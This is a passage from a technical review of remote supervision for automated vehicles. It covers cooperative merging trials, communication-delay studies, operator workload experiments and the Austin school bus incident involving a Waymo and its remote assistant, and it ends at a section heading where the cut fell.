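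The Osaka driver intervened once in about 80 manoeuvres, far less often than the trigger rule would call a supervisor in busy traffic. The driver was already in the bus and could wait until a problem appeared. The rule has to call a remote supervisor before anyone knows which merge will go wrong, because someone who first had to understand the scene might otherwise be too late.

The Osaka results also show how hard it is to detect every vehicle. In a sample hour of clear weather, the sensors at the junction detected all 160 vehicles, but in an hour of rain they missed 7 of 216. Under the trigger rule, an undetected highway vehicle is particularly dangerous because it does not trigger a request. The sensors also covered only about 130 metres before the merge. A highway car at 67 mph has a five-second reachable zone of 187.5 metres, so faster roads would need sensors with a longer range.

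Trucks need even more warning because they accelerate slowly. 中川, 山本 and colleagues, in *自動運転トラック向け路車協調システムの開発*, describe trials at three merges on the Shin-Tomei Expressway, where an automated truck slowed down on the ramp and then accelerated at the right moment to fit in with the traffic. With roadside support, the driver behind changed lanes to avoid the truck in 4% of merges, much less often than without it. Support therefore seems to make the truck's merge less disruptive, at least when the driver behind has another lane to move into.

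In another version on the same expressway, the vehicle on the main road adjusts. *国土交通省道路局の取組み*, from Japan's transport ministry (MLIT), describes sensors that detect vehicles on the ramp and alert an automated truck, which changes its speed early to avoid braking hard. This is close to what a cooperative vehicle does on the ring road. Electronic signs warn human drivers that an automated truck is coming, which helps explain its behaviour in a way that an ordinary road would not. From March 2025 the trucks also had a priority lane between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., except on weekends and holidays. Drivers may be less patient at rush hour and without a warning sign.

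Later trials extend this work to other vehicles and busier roads. In June 2026 the ministry invited participants for tests on the Tohoku Expressway that include articulated trucks and passenger cars for the first time (MLIT, *高速道路における路車協調実証実験について募集します*, 2026). A merging trial on a busy Tokyo expressway ramp is planned for September to November 2026 (Robotics and Automation News, 2026).

### Vehicles that cooperate directly

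In most of the Japanese trials, the vehicles receive information from the road but do not exchange plans with one another. Tests of direct cooperation have been smaller, and one of them shows how an announced plan can fail. *VP-AutoTest* (2025) reports a test of joint decision-making between two automated cars on its platform, which mixes real and simulated vehicles. One of the real cars put more weight on comfort and braked more gently than it had in simulation, which triggered an emergency response from the other car.

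The same could happen at a merge, where a connected vehicle that brakes more gently than announced would arrive early, possibly while the merging vehicle is there. At 20 metres per second, a car half a second early is ten metres ahead of its announced position, twice its own length. The safety margin that Hickert and colleagues treat as optional would therefore be necessary in practice, and its size would have to be based on measurements of how closely real vehicles follow their plans.

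A field test by Fang and colleagues made limited use of human drivers. Each run had five to twelve vehicles at sites such as junctions and roundabouts. Two or three were real automated vehicles, and most of the human-driven vehicles were simulated. In one test, an experienced driver in a real car received suggestions from the system and could ignore them. Fang and colleagues conclude that the method can guide human drivers towards choices that benefit everyone. However, a driver who knows about the experiment and sees advice on a screen is in a very different position from a commuter who sees the car ahead slow down for no obvious reason.

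Research on negotiated manoeuvres still relies mainly on simulation. *Multi-Target Maneuver Coordinations* (2026) simulates a six-lane highway on which a vehicle asks others for space before changing lanes. The vehicles have half a second to agree and up to eight seconds in total to finish. Active manoeuvres must be at least 400 metres apart to avoid interfering with one another, which limits a five-kilometre road to about a dozen at once in each direction. If each manoeuvre took the full eight seconds, a single ramp could serve at most 450 merging vehicles an hour, so a busy ramp might need a faster method.

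A companion study, *When Cooperation Should End* (2026), examines when vehicles should cancel an agreed manoeuvre. In its simulations, the vehicle making room brakes at 2 m/s² for one second and then holds its speed, which slows it by only about 7 km/h. This is gentle for the drivers behind but creates space slowly, leaving more time for conditions to change. If the vehicle withdraws its offer of space three seconds before a merge, the merging vehicle suddenly needs a supervisor and has less than the five seconds the trigger rule is meant to guarantee.

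### One hundred cars in Nashville

The largest road experiment with cooperative driving had a different aim, which was to smooth out stop-and-go waves. In these waves, drivers brake a little harder than the car in front until traffic further back comes to a halt. A car that keeps a steadier speed can absorb part of the wave and save fuel for everyone behind it. In November 2022, researchers in the CIRCLES project put 100 Nissan Rogues with experimental cruise control on Interstate 24 near Nashville for five days, as described in Vanderbilt University's *AI-powered cruise control system may pave the way to fuel efficiency*.

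The final report, *CIRCLES*, puts the cars' share of local traffic at "upwards of 2%". Vanderbilt University's *CIRCLES* project page gives about 5% and reports that the experiment reduced stop-and-go waves and fuel use. Both shares are far below the 25% at which the California simulations begin.

*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) analysed a single automated vehicle in one of the four lanes of an interstate in Nashville, where roadside equipment tracked all the vehicles around it. Although the human drivers behind it could overtake, the automated vehicle measurably reduced both the variation in traffic speed over time and the differences in speed between vehicles.

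This is stronger evidence for the idea of holding drivers back than any simulation can give, because the drivers were real and had other lanes available. But the experiment took place in dense traffic, where overtaking gains little. The car's task was also to keep traffic moving evenly, whereas a cooperative vehicle has to open a gap at a particular place and time. Drivers have more room and more reason to overtake in free-flowing traffic at 67 mph, the case that worries Hickert and colleagues most. CIRCLES did not measure how often they would overtake there, or whether they would pull back in before the merge.

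### Who shares plans today

Few cars on the road can use vehicle-to-everything communication (V2X), the radio links that let vehicles exchange messages with each other and with roadside equipment. In the United States, GAO (2022), the congressional audit office, found that transport agencies in 38 states held licences to use V2X but that few carmakers had built vehicles able to exchange safety messages. The radio regulator, the FCC, had changed the required technology in 2020, requiring users to move from the older system, DSRC, to C-V2X, which is based on mobile-phone standards. The government's 2024 plan set a goal of equipping 20% of the national highway system by 2028. For carmakers, RCR Wireless' *DoT releases national V2X plan* lists a goal of only two companies committing to build compatible vehicles by the 2028 model year.

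China has made more progress equipping roads than cars. TechInsights' *China C-V2X* (2026) counts 20 cities with full coverage and more than 11,000 roadside units, but only about 4% of vehicles could use the technology in 2025. It forecasts about 25% by 2030, depending on government policy.

Most of these links would not make a vehicle "connected" as Hickert and colleagues use the term. The messages cover information such as speed, position and road conditions, according to LAist's *U.S. presses the reset button on technology that lets cars talk*. A merging vehicle therefore receives a highway car's current position but not its planned path, so the car's reachable zone stays at full length.

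Companies could send planned paths between their own vehicles without waiting for a national standard, but there is no public sign that rival fleets exchange them. Companies are reluctant to share even crash records. Robohub's *Why companies don't share AV crash data and how they could* quotes the researcher Hauke Sandhaus, who says that competition centres on who has crash data, because a company can use it to train its software to avoid the same mistakes. This is only indirect evidence of how companies would treat live path plans, which are a different kind of information and may reveal less.

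In the ring-road model, the benefit of sharing paths depends heavily on companies sharing with each other. Suppose half of the 16 vehicles on the ring are automated and each full reachable zone covers a tenth of it. If none of them shares its path, a merging vehicle needs a supervisor 81% of the time. If all eight share, the figure falls to 58%. If the eight are split equally among four companies that share only within their own fleets, it is 77%, so each company gets less than a fifth of the reduction that full sharing provides.

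## Communication delay and the time to take over

The staffing estimates so far assume that a supervisor who takes over a merge drives about as well as an attentive person in the car. But a remote supervisor has to deal with communication delay in both directions, may know nothing about the car's situation when asked to take over, and has perhaps five seconds to understand it.

### The study behind the 300-millisecond figure

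According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, research suggests that a delay of only 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The research is a simulator experiment that Stefan Neumeier and five colleagues published in 2019. *Enabling Teleoperated Driving in Everyday's Traffic Scenarios* (Neumeier, 2023) describes the experiment in full.

Twenty-eight licensed drivers with no training in remote driving sat at a steering wheel and pedals in front of three monitors. They followed a winding road, drove a slalom between pylons and parked between other cars. They did each task with 0, 150 and 300 milliseconds of delay added in each direction. The equipment added another 67 milliseconds, so the total delay between turning the wheel and seeing the result was 67, 367 or 667 milliseconds.

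| Median result | 67 ms in total | 367 ms in total | 667 ms in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed, slalom | 20.1 km/h | 17.9 km/h | 14.9 km/h |
| Average speed, winding road | 38.3 km/h | 34.6 km/h | 31.4 km/h |
| Workload score from a questionnaire, all tasks | 4.5 | 7.5 | 13 |

At the longest delay, the car's position across the road varied about a third more than with no added delay, both in the slalom and on the winding road. In the slalom, drivers also crossed the edge line significantly more often. Delay did not significantly affect parking, which drivers did at about 4 km/h.

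The experiment measured how smoothly and accurately people drove on simulated roads with no other traffic, so it can't show how many crashes a delay would cause. People also slowed down as the delay grew, which probably hid part of the delay's effect on their steering.

The figure of 300 milliseconds is also ambiguous, since it can mean a one-way or a round-trip delay. Steering clearly got worse with a delay of 300 milliseconds in each direction, or 600 for the round trip. Neumeier recommends staying below 300 milliseconds for the round trip, or 150 in each direction, even for trained operators. Markey's office compares 300 milliseconds with the one-way delays that companies reported. This matches the one-way delay at which steering clearly got worse, but it is twice Neumeier's recommended limit.

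### Longer and varying delays

Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer (2026), in *Driving Through the Network*, tested harder situations, including a rolling obstacle, people stepping off a bus and a faulty railway crossing. Twenty-five people each drove a simulated route five times. The simulator had a total built-in delay of 413 milliseconds. The researchers added 100 or 300 milliseconds to this and varied the picture quality.

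When the added delay was 300 milliseconds instead of 100, people corrected their steering significantly more often but did not drive significantly slower. They crashed about 2.3 times as often, but crashes were so rare that the true effect could be anything from a 31% reduction to a more than sevenfold increase. Even the shortest delay tested exceeded the limit that Neumeier recommends, so the experiment does not show how much better people would drive with a delay within that limit.

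Trautmannsheimer and colleagues put more weight on heart rate, which they report rises with delay before driving visibly worsens. Their table casts doubt on this because it also shows the interval between heartbeats getting longer as the delay grows, whereas a faster heart has shorter intervals.

*The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) reports a similar pattern for people steering a mobile robot at six levels of delay. As the delay grew, they slowed down but still strayed further from the path. Beyond a certain delay, they became much less able to compensate.

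Delay on a mobile network also varies from moment to moment, and several earlier studies found that people cope better with a constant delay. Neumeier could not confirm this. On a longer road where the delay changed from one stretch to the next, drivers' average position in the lane was significantly worse than with any constant delay on the winding road. But their position did not vary significantly more than with either of the constant added delays. The longer road had a different shape and people drove it much faster, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of varying delay.

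People weren't good at recognising varying delay either. Of the 28 participants, 17 named unpredictable delays as a problem when the delay varied, but so did nine when it was constant at its longest and three when no delay was added.

Trained staff may cope better than the people in these simulators. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) studied remote driving on real roads in Las Vegas and found that safety-related events, such as braking late for traffic signs, were most frequent among drivers with less than 200 km of experience. *Learning from Disengagements* (2025) covers 25 trained remote drivers over 14,292 km, with a safety driver ready to intervene. It analyses the interventions by speed, experience and type of situation, but not by delay, so it doesn't show how much training compensates for delay.

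### Delay on public networks

The delay comes from both the network and the equipment at either end. To measure the whole loop, Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, attached motion sensors to the steering wheels of a remote station and a car in Luxembourg. When the car's wheel moved, a light came on in front of the car's camera, and a sensor on the remote monitor recorded when the light appeared on screen.

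Over commercial 4G and 5G networks, the remote-driving loop took about 500 milliseconds. Up to 60% of that was the delay between the remote driver turning the wheel and the car's own wheel turning, so measuring only the video delay could miss more than half of the total.

Some of the same researchers had earlier tested remote driving of a Kia Soul over 5G. In *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving*, Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues (2025) measured an average delay of 202 milliseconds from camera to screen, while a round trip over the network took only 47 milliseconds. Faster cameras, video processing and steering motors would therefore probably reduce the total delay more than a faster network would.

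Remote driving systems typically aim for a total delay of 100 to 150 milliseconds, according to *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (Cauchi, Solida and colleagues, 2026). The Luxembourg loop took more than three times as long, even though the car was parked and so avoided weak signals and handovers between masts. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues cite network delays of up to 358 milliseconds in the United States. With the Luxembourg equipment, a network that slow would bring the loop to roughly 0.8 seconds, in which time a car at 67 mph travels 24 metres.

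Cauchi and colleagues tested a car that drove laps of part of Modena, Italy, at about 30 km/h. It sent the same video over 5G and over short-range radio to roadside units. Short-range reception dropped whenever the car left the units' range, but 5G carried the video through those stretches. Both links had intermittent gaps. Italy's 5G networks were lightly used, so a busier network might do worse.

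Cauchi and colleagues conclude that the radio was faster than 5G for 96.7% of the video packets. But their printed formula implies the opposite, so either the formula has the wrong sign or the conclusion is reversed. The finding about coverage does not depend on this.

In Neumeier's test drives in Germany, the median network round trip was about 55 milliseconds, but the network varied too much for remote driving to be available at all times. If a remote driver loses the picture for one second, the vehicle travels 8 metres unseen at 30 km/h and 30 metres at 108 km/h. The frequency of such gaps matters more for safety than the average delay.

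### What the companies reported

Markey's office asked seven companies for their average and worst-case delays. The table converts the answers into the distance a vehicle travels during the delay. The figures are for one direction, except Zoox's, for which the office doesn't specify a direction.

| Company | Reported delay | Distance at 30 mph | Distance at 67 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, US centres (median) | 150 ms | 2.0 m | 4.5 m |
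| Waymo, overseas centres (median) | 250 ms | 3.4 m | 7.5 m |
| May Mobility, usual range | 100–140 ms | 1.3–1.9 m | 3.0–4.2 m |
| May Mobility, worst case | 500 ms | 6.7 m | 15 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 2.7 m | 6.0 m |
| Motional, vehicle to agent | 300 ms | 4.0 m | 9.0 m |
| Motional, agent to vehicle | 80 ms | 1.1 m | 2.4 m |
| Zoox, worst case | 333 ms | 4.5 m | 10 m |

Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. Aurora wrote that its trucks must remain safe even if no specialist answers, for example by pulling off the freeway (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*).

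Waymo's median delay is 150 milliseconds, so about half of its messages take longer, and the company gave no worst case. May Mobility's worst case is about four times its usual delay, so the longest delays can be far above the median.

Doubling Waymo's one-way delays gives a round trip of 300 milliseconds from its US centres, which is Neumeier's limit for remote driving, and 500 milliseconds from overseas. Nuro's round trip would be about 400 milliseconds, and Motional's is 380. Exceeding the limit does not make these services unsafe, because the companies' staff give advice and do not steer. But the delays suggest that the companies could not safely switch to remote driving in traffic over the same links.

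Waymo and Markey's office also disagree about how much distance matters. Waymo argues in its letter that the network route matters much more than physical distance, and that its two US centres have the same delay although they are over 1,000 miles apart. Markey's office points to the extra 100 milliseconds from the Philippines. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so a signal needs at least 55 milliseconds to travel the roughly 11,000 km from San Francisco to Manila. Distance therefore makes little difference within the United States but could account for over half of the extra delay from the Philippines.

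### Five seconds to take over

Takeover time is much longer than any of these delays. The trigger rule gives a supervisor at least five seconds' warning, which Hickert and colleagues treat as enough to take control. The main support for that figure is Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis of 129 studies, which concerns people sitting in the car.

Someone in the driver's seat, even if they are looking at a phone, can feel the car brake or turn, probably knows what kind of road it is on, and can look up to see the surrounding traffic. A remote supervisor may have spent the previous minute helping a car in another city. They have to recognise the situation from a screen, find the merge point and judge the speed of approaching cars without feeling the motion of the car they are supervising. This probably takes longer, so five seconds is an optimistic estimate for a remote supervisor.

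The delay experiments don't show how quickly supervisors can take over safely, because people in Neumeier's simulator knew the task in advance and drove it from the start. A proper test would interrupt supervisors at unpredictable moments, connect them to an unfamiliar car at highway speed and measure how long they took to act safely. It would also have to report the slowest responses, because with an average of five seconds, many people would respond too late.

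A delay of a few seconds can leave a car on a ramp too little room to stop. The merging car in the earlier example is travelling at 20 metres per second when it calls a supervisor, 137.5 metres before the merge point. If it holds its speed for the five seconds the supervisor needs to get ready, it has 37.5 metres left and must brake at 5.3 m/s² to stop in time, which is hard braking but possible on a dry road. A half-second control loop like the one in Luxembourg adds another 10 metres of travel and raises the required braking to 7.3 m/s², close to an emergency stop. If the supervisor needs seven seconds, the car passes the merge point before the supervisor is ready.

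The car could gain time by slowing down as soon as it calls. With comfortable braking of 1.67 m/s², it would have 58 metres left after five seconds and could easily stop. But it would then be doing 12 metres per second beside traffic doing 30, which would make the merge harder.

### Answering a call and taking control

Remote assistance centres often answer within seconds, but this is weak evidence of how quickly a person could take over the driving. Waymo's average of "a matter of seconds" is the time from the vehicle's request to the arrival of advice. An agent needs to understand only the lane to say whether it is closed, but someone who takes over the driving has to notice everything that might hit the car and keep track of it until the manoeuvre is over.

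Waymo also says that its alerts asking staff to confirm a collision should reach them in about 100 milliseconds, which doesn't include the time staff need to understand the alert.

Tesla largely avoids the problem by allowing direct control only when the car has almost stopped. Its system also checks the connection quality before accepting commands. At the maximum speed of 10 mph, the car moves 2.2 metres in half a second.

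Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped vehicle from a traffic lane onto the shoulder of a fast road, which prompts the vehicle to creep forward at 2 mph. At that speed, the vehicle travels less than half a metre during a half-second delay. In February 2026, the company said it had never used the tool outside training. Both companies give the remote person time to understand the scene by starting with the vehicle stopped or nearly stopped, which is not possible when a car is merging.

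### When the vehicle keeps driving

Companies whose staff only give advice argue that delay matters much less to them, because the vehicle still drives itself and can reject outdated advice. Zoox told Markey that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality, even if the person giving it had seen old images. May Mobility's system blocks expired commands. Motional says its vehicles usually ask for help when they are stationary or moving very slowly.

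The argument is convincing when the vehicle can check the advice with its own sensors. In Waymo's example, a car delayed following a suggested path because it had detected a cyclist who would soon be in the way. In a picture 250 milliseconds old, a cyclist travelling at 5 metres per second appears more than a metre behind their real position, but the car doesn't rely on that picture to avoid them.

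The argument is less convincing when the advice concerns something the vehicle couldn't work out for itself. If a vehicle requests advice on whether a police officer is waving it through, it may not be able to recognise that the officer has since signalled it to stop. The argument is also less convincing when the advice was wrong from the start, as when a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from an agent.

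In such cases, the time the agent takes to reply is probably a bigger problem than the link delay. An agent who studies the scene for three seconds before replying makes the advice far more out of date than the extra 100 milliseconds of link delay from the Philippines does.

The argument also assumes that the vehicle can wait safely. Several companies say their vehicles will pull over if the connection fails or becomes too slow. Markey's office objects that the vehicle would have to be able to pull over without the help it had requested. The office also notes that no research or federal standard has identified the delay at which remote assistance becomes dangerous. A single limit may not be possible, because a ten-second wait that is harmless in a parking bay could be fatal on a railway crossing.

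### Designs that tolerate delay

To make up for some of the delay, a predictive display shows the operator where the car will be when the next command takes effect. Earlier research cited by Neumeier found that this can help. The display works best for the operator's own car, because other road users are harder to predict. *Should Teleoperation Be like Driving in a Car?* (2024) criticises such displays for improving only what the operator sees, not the controls.

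Driving more slowly also helps. Neumeier proposes software that suggests a lower speed as the delay grows, based on braking distance, curves and the distance to the car in front. For braking, the reduction can be small. Suppose a driver reacts in one second and brakes at 6 m/s². From 30 mph, the car stops in 28 metres. With an extra half-second of delay, it stops in the same distance from 26 mph. On a highway, slowing from 67 to 62 mph offsets the same extra delay. But steering corrections still arrive late, and a car joining fast traffic cannot slow down much without creating a new danger.

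Other designs deal with the network. Operators could limit remote driving to roads where measurements show the connection is good enough, or send the video over two links at once, as Cauchi and colleagues did in Modena.

A more fundamental change is to send the vehicle a path instead of steering commands. Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements*, distinguish between supporting the vehicle's driving functions and replacing them, and a suggested path is a form of support. Suppose a robotaxi has stopped behind a parked lorry. The operator draws a 20-metre path around the lorry, which the robotaxi follows at 5 mph for about nine seconds. The lorry and the kerb don't move, so a path drawn on a picture half a second old still avoids them. The robotaxi's computer corrects its steering without waiting for the network,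 whereas a remote driver would make each correction half a second late. If the connection fails halfway, the robotaxi can finish the path or stop on it.

Only moving road users can make the path out of date, and the robotaxi has to watch for those itself. They are the main difficulty in a highway merge. A gap in traffic at 67 mph moves 15 metres in half a second, and the driver behind it may be closing it. The merging vehicle would have to decide for itself whether the gap was still safe, even though it called a supervisor to make that decision.

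## What one operator can handle, and the school bus error

Communication delay would be a problem even if supervisors never made mistakes. Real supervisors also get overloaded, lose concentration and give wrong answers, and the staffing formulas leave all of this out.

### Several requests at once

In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) tested how many requests one person can handle at once. Twenty-three people with no experience of remote operation guided simulated vehicles through motorway road works. Between one and four vehicles requested help at the same moment, and the participant had two minutes to get them all through. The vehicles controlled their own speed and avoided collisions, so the participant only had to supply a path. The three ways to do this were drawing the path with the mouse, clicking a series of points, and choosing from paths that the software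 suggested.

| Requests at once | Workload score (20-point scale) | Deviation from the lane centre, compared with one request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | – |
| 2 | 7.8 | 17% more |
| 3 | 8.9 | 34% more |
| 4 | 9.5 | 25% more |

With more requests, people also left more of them unfinished and kept stopped vehicles waiting longer. How people gave a path mattered almost as much as the number of requests. Workload averaged 6.1 when they chose a suggested path, 8.0 when they clicked points and 9.7 when they drew one. At the normal zoom level, one vehicle needed at least ten drawn paths to get through but only three menu choices.

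Better software can therefore let one person help more vehicles. But in this experiment at least one of the suggested paths was always suitable, so the results could not show whether people would notice a bad suggestion. Someone who accepts whatever the software offers will look fast and relaxed as long as the software is right.

Colley and colleagues suggest that one to three simultaneous requests may be an appropriate range, and they lean towards two because they say satisfaction was highest there. They seem to have misread the satisfaction scores. They note that lower scores are better, and two requests scored 0.47 against −0.86 for one, so people were less satisfied with two.

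An operator who can handle only three requests at once can still cover many more than three vehicles. Suppose one person covers 43 vehicles, each of which makes one 30-second request an hour. Even if that person answers requests one at a time, three or more will be open at once less than 5% of the time. The limit matters mainly when something causes many vehicles to request help at the same time.

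When several requests were open, participants spent only a few percent of their viewing time on the list of waiting requests. One participant wanted the display to switch automatically to the most urgent case, much as Swamy and colleagues' software did for robots. In Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment, most of the waiting occurred because problems went unnoticed, so a list that people rarely look at is a poor way to alert them to a new request.

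Colley and colleagues also describe HAVOC, an earlier project in which 15 people each monitored ten automated trucks and had to help in five events. Participants complained that they lacked information, including a view all around the truck, and could not tell when the truck was ready to drive itself again. This uncertainty could lengthen handling time, because supervisors can't safely move on to the next truck until they know the current one no longer needs them.

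### Doing something else at the same time

In *Human-centered design and evaluation of a workplace for the remote assistance* (2024), Schrank, Walocha and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center tested 34 people with the professional background that German law requires for remote assistance. Working at a seven-screen workstation, they handled three kinds of request. In one, they had to recognise that the "obstacles" on the road were buildings reflected in a puddle, and clear the vehicle to continue. In the other two, they set waypoints for a path or selected a different route.

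In some runs, participants also did a memory task, comparing each item in a sequence with the previous one (the easy version) or the item two back (the hard version). The task stood in for other work, such as a second vehicle's request. Participants rated their own situation awareness, which means perceiving what matters in a scene, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. The figures below are averages over the three kinds of request.

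| | No memory task | Easy version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to accept a request | 7.0 s | 6.2 s | 6.1 s |
| Time to resolve it | 43.5 s | 40.6 s | 47.4 s |
| Situation awareness (−5 to 13) | 7.6 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Workload (1 to 21) | 6.5 | 8.7 | 10.3 |

People resolved requests fastest with the easy memory task, and the only significant difference in speed was between the easy and hard versions. These results only partly support Schrank and colleagues' conclusion that people became slower as mental load increased. The evidence that situation awareness fell with the hard version is clearer.

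A modest slowdown can lead to many more missed requests. The hard version took about a sixth longer than the easy one. If supervisors slowed down that much during a busy period, an offered load of 10 would become 11.7, and a team of 20 would miss about 1 request in 130 instead of 1 in 535. The loss formula leaves out this effect because it uses the same handling time however busy the team is.

The time to accept a request is also a problem for the cooperative merging scheme. People with nothing else to do took about seven seconds to accept, before they began to work on the problem. They had no reason to rush, since in Germany the vehicle must already have stopped safely and the assistant's help must not be urgent. Urgent alerts would surely get faster responses. But the trigger rule allows as little as five seconds for the whole takeover, and Colley and colleagues cite a 2021 report in which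 Mary Cummings and others consider takeovers within seconds at high speed unsafe.

Schrank and colleagues recommend that assistants do only work directly related to assistance and that someone else handle jobs such as talking to passengers. This counts against having idle merge supervisors do remote assistance. In the loss formula, switching between the two takes no time and does not affect performance, but a person who leaves one vehicle's problem to take over another's merge may still be thinking about the first.

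Better workstations can recover some of the loss. *User-Centered Development and Evaluation of an Adaptive and Modular Human-Machine Interface*, a dissertation from the same centre, reports significantly lower workload and higher situation awareness with its interface. Tener and Lanir, whose 2022 guidelines Colley and colleagues adapted, recommend that an interface emphasise why the vehicle needs help, give information about the road and suggest what to do.

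None of this provides an error rate. Schrank and colleagues judged performance on the driving problems by how long people took. They also had people rate their own situation awareness, but this is a weak substitute for accuracy because the questionnaire seems to follow confidence more than knowledge. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) cites a direct comparison that found this.

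### Long quiet periods

Too little work can also be a problem. Wang and colleagues write that long periods of routine monitoring lead people to disengage, and then a rare hazard suddenly requires their full attention. High coverage makes this more likely because it requires spare staff. In the earlier example, 20 supervisors with a load of 5 were idle three-quarters of the time.

How much this matters depends on the job. Someone who monitors vehicles continuously has to notice the problem, so if their attention lapses, nobody may respond. An assistant only has to respond to an alert, but the alert may come after half an hour with nothing to do, and the assistant then has to understand an unfamiliar scene quickly.

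In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, eighteen people watched a simulated car or drone, and in each trial up to three other vehicles converged on it after roughly ten seconds. Participants soon knew that something was about to happen, so the experiment did not test the effect of long quiet periods. It compared ways of presenting the hazards, and people reported better situation awareness, without more workload, when a vibrating vest indicated where each hazard was. This held even when the screens were off and they had only the vest. The vest may work very well, but the questionnaire may also partly measure confidence.

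The sessions were also short. Colley and colleagues' sessions lasted about 80 minutes, and they describe their participants as alert and refreshed. Schrank and colleagues' sessions lasted about two and a half hours, including training. Aurora's remote specialists work 12-hour shifts, day or night, so these experiments provide little evidence about how well someone performs in the eleventh hour.

At least in their stated policies, companies take fatigue and distraction seriously. Aurora trains its specialists about fatigue and gives them time off if they report being tired, according to Interiano. It also limits irrelevant conversation and personal devices at their desks, and has them leave their workstations for breaks. May Mobility's agents fill in a questionnaire before each shift on whether they are rested and sober, and a manager also assesses them. Schrank and colleagues describe the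 kind of accident such rules try to prevent. A train controller at Bad Aibling in Germany was playing a game on his phone when two trains collided on a single track, killing twelve people.

### The wrong answer in Austin

In the best-documented mistake by a remote assistant, the assistant wrongly answered a yes-or-no question about a school bus. The mistake did not involve several vehicles or a split-second takeover. The road had no central divider, and on such roads Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals.

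The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but does not regulate. Its preliminary report on investigation HWY26FH007, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026. It happened in daylight, in clear weather and on a dry road.

1. A school bus heading west stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out.
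2. An empty Waymo vehicle heading east stopped for the bus, and was the first vehicle to do so. Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane next to it.
3. The stationary Waymo sent a prompt to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus, this time in the eastbound lane beside the Waymo.
5. A remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
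6. The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

Six vehicles, the Waymo and five driven by humans, passed the bus illegally, but none crashed. The Waymo had correctly stayed stopped until a human answered its prompt. If nobody had answered, it might have stayed where it was.

The NTSB has not explained why the assistant answered "No", or published the images the assistant saw or the time they took to reply. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked whether the assistant held a US driver's licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. Neither a missing licence nor a slow connection looks like a probable cause. Waymo exempts only overseas staff from holding a US licence, and this assistant was in Michigan. The median delay from Waymo's US centres is 150 milliseconds, and the stop arms were still out when the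 vehicle drove off after the answer, so a picture that old would normally have shown them. An unusually long delay, a poor picture or a lapse of attention remains possible.

### Why the vehicle accepted the answer

All seven companies that Markey's office questioned assured it that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo wrote that its system can reject a suggestion "if it deems it appropriate". May Mobility wrote that its system must validate and approve every suggestion, and Aurora wrote that its trucks act on a suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so. Markey's office argues that the school bus case casts doubt on these assurances.

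The NTSB has not yet explained why the vehicle accepted the answer either, but the prompt suggests a reason. To reject bad advice, a vehicle has to recognise that the advice is bad. This one asked because it wasn't certain whether the bus was showing its signals, so it had little basis for overruling the assistant.

A check for collisions might not have helped. The bus was on the other side of the road and the Waymo's lane may well have been clear, so driving on could have looked physically safe. The law requires drivers to wait because a child might step into the road a moment later.

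The vehicle can detect and refuse a path that would hit a parked car. The assurances are therefore much stronger against that error than against misreading a signal or a sign, which is the task where the vehicle most needs a human.

A vehicle could still treat the two possible answers differently. If an assistant wrongly answers "yes" to the school bus prompt, the vehicle waits a minute or so longer than necessary, but after a wrong "no" it may drive past children. It would therefore make sense to require more evidence for "no", for example by having a second person confirm it or by waiting until the bus moves.

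### Recall and later incidents

School buses were already a known problem for Waymo. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation after a media report of a Waymo passing a stopped school bus in Atlanta (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*). The Austin school district then documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop operating while students were travelling to and from school. On 24 November, NHTSA emailed Waymo to ask whether it had done so or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

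Waymo identified a software problem that contributed to its vehicles slowing or stopping for a school bus and then driving on, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). It updated the software on 17 November and said it believed its vehicles now performed better than human drivers around school buses. The school district reported five more incidents that month, after Waymo said it had made the updates. In December, Waymo formally recalled 3,067 vehicles for the software update they had already received.

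The wrong answer in Austin came eight weeks after that update. Two days later, another Waymo passed a bus on a route for students with special needs. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that another case occurred on 25 March 2026, while children were boarding.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA will also look for the causes of these later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA treats the total number of incidents as confidential. The published figures do not separate cases in which a remote assistant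 gave a wrong answer from those in which the software acted alone. These cases need different remedies, because software that recognises buses better would make fewer requests but would not make the assistants' answers more accurate.

Waymo says it has made significant improvements around school buses and has received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging but limited evidence, because the period includes the summer holidays and a vehicle gets a citation only if someone reports it or a camera records it. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the NTSB's detailed final report to take 12 to 24 months.

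### Crashes and the remote assistant's part in them

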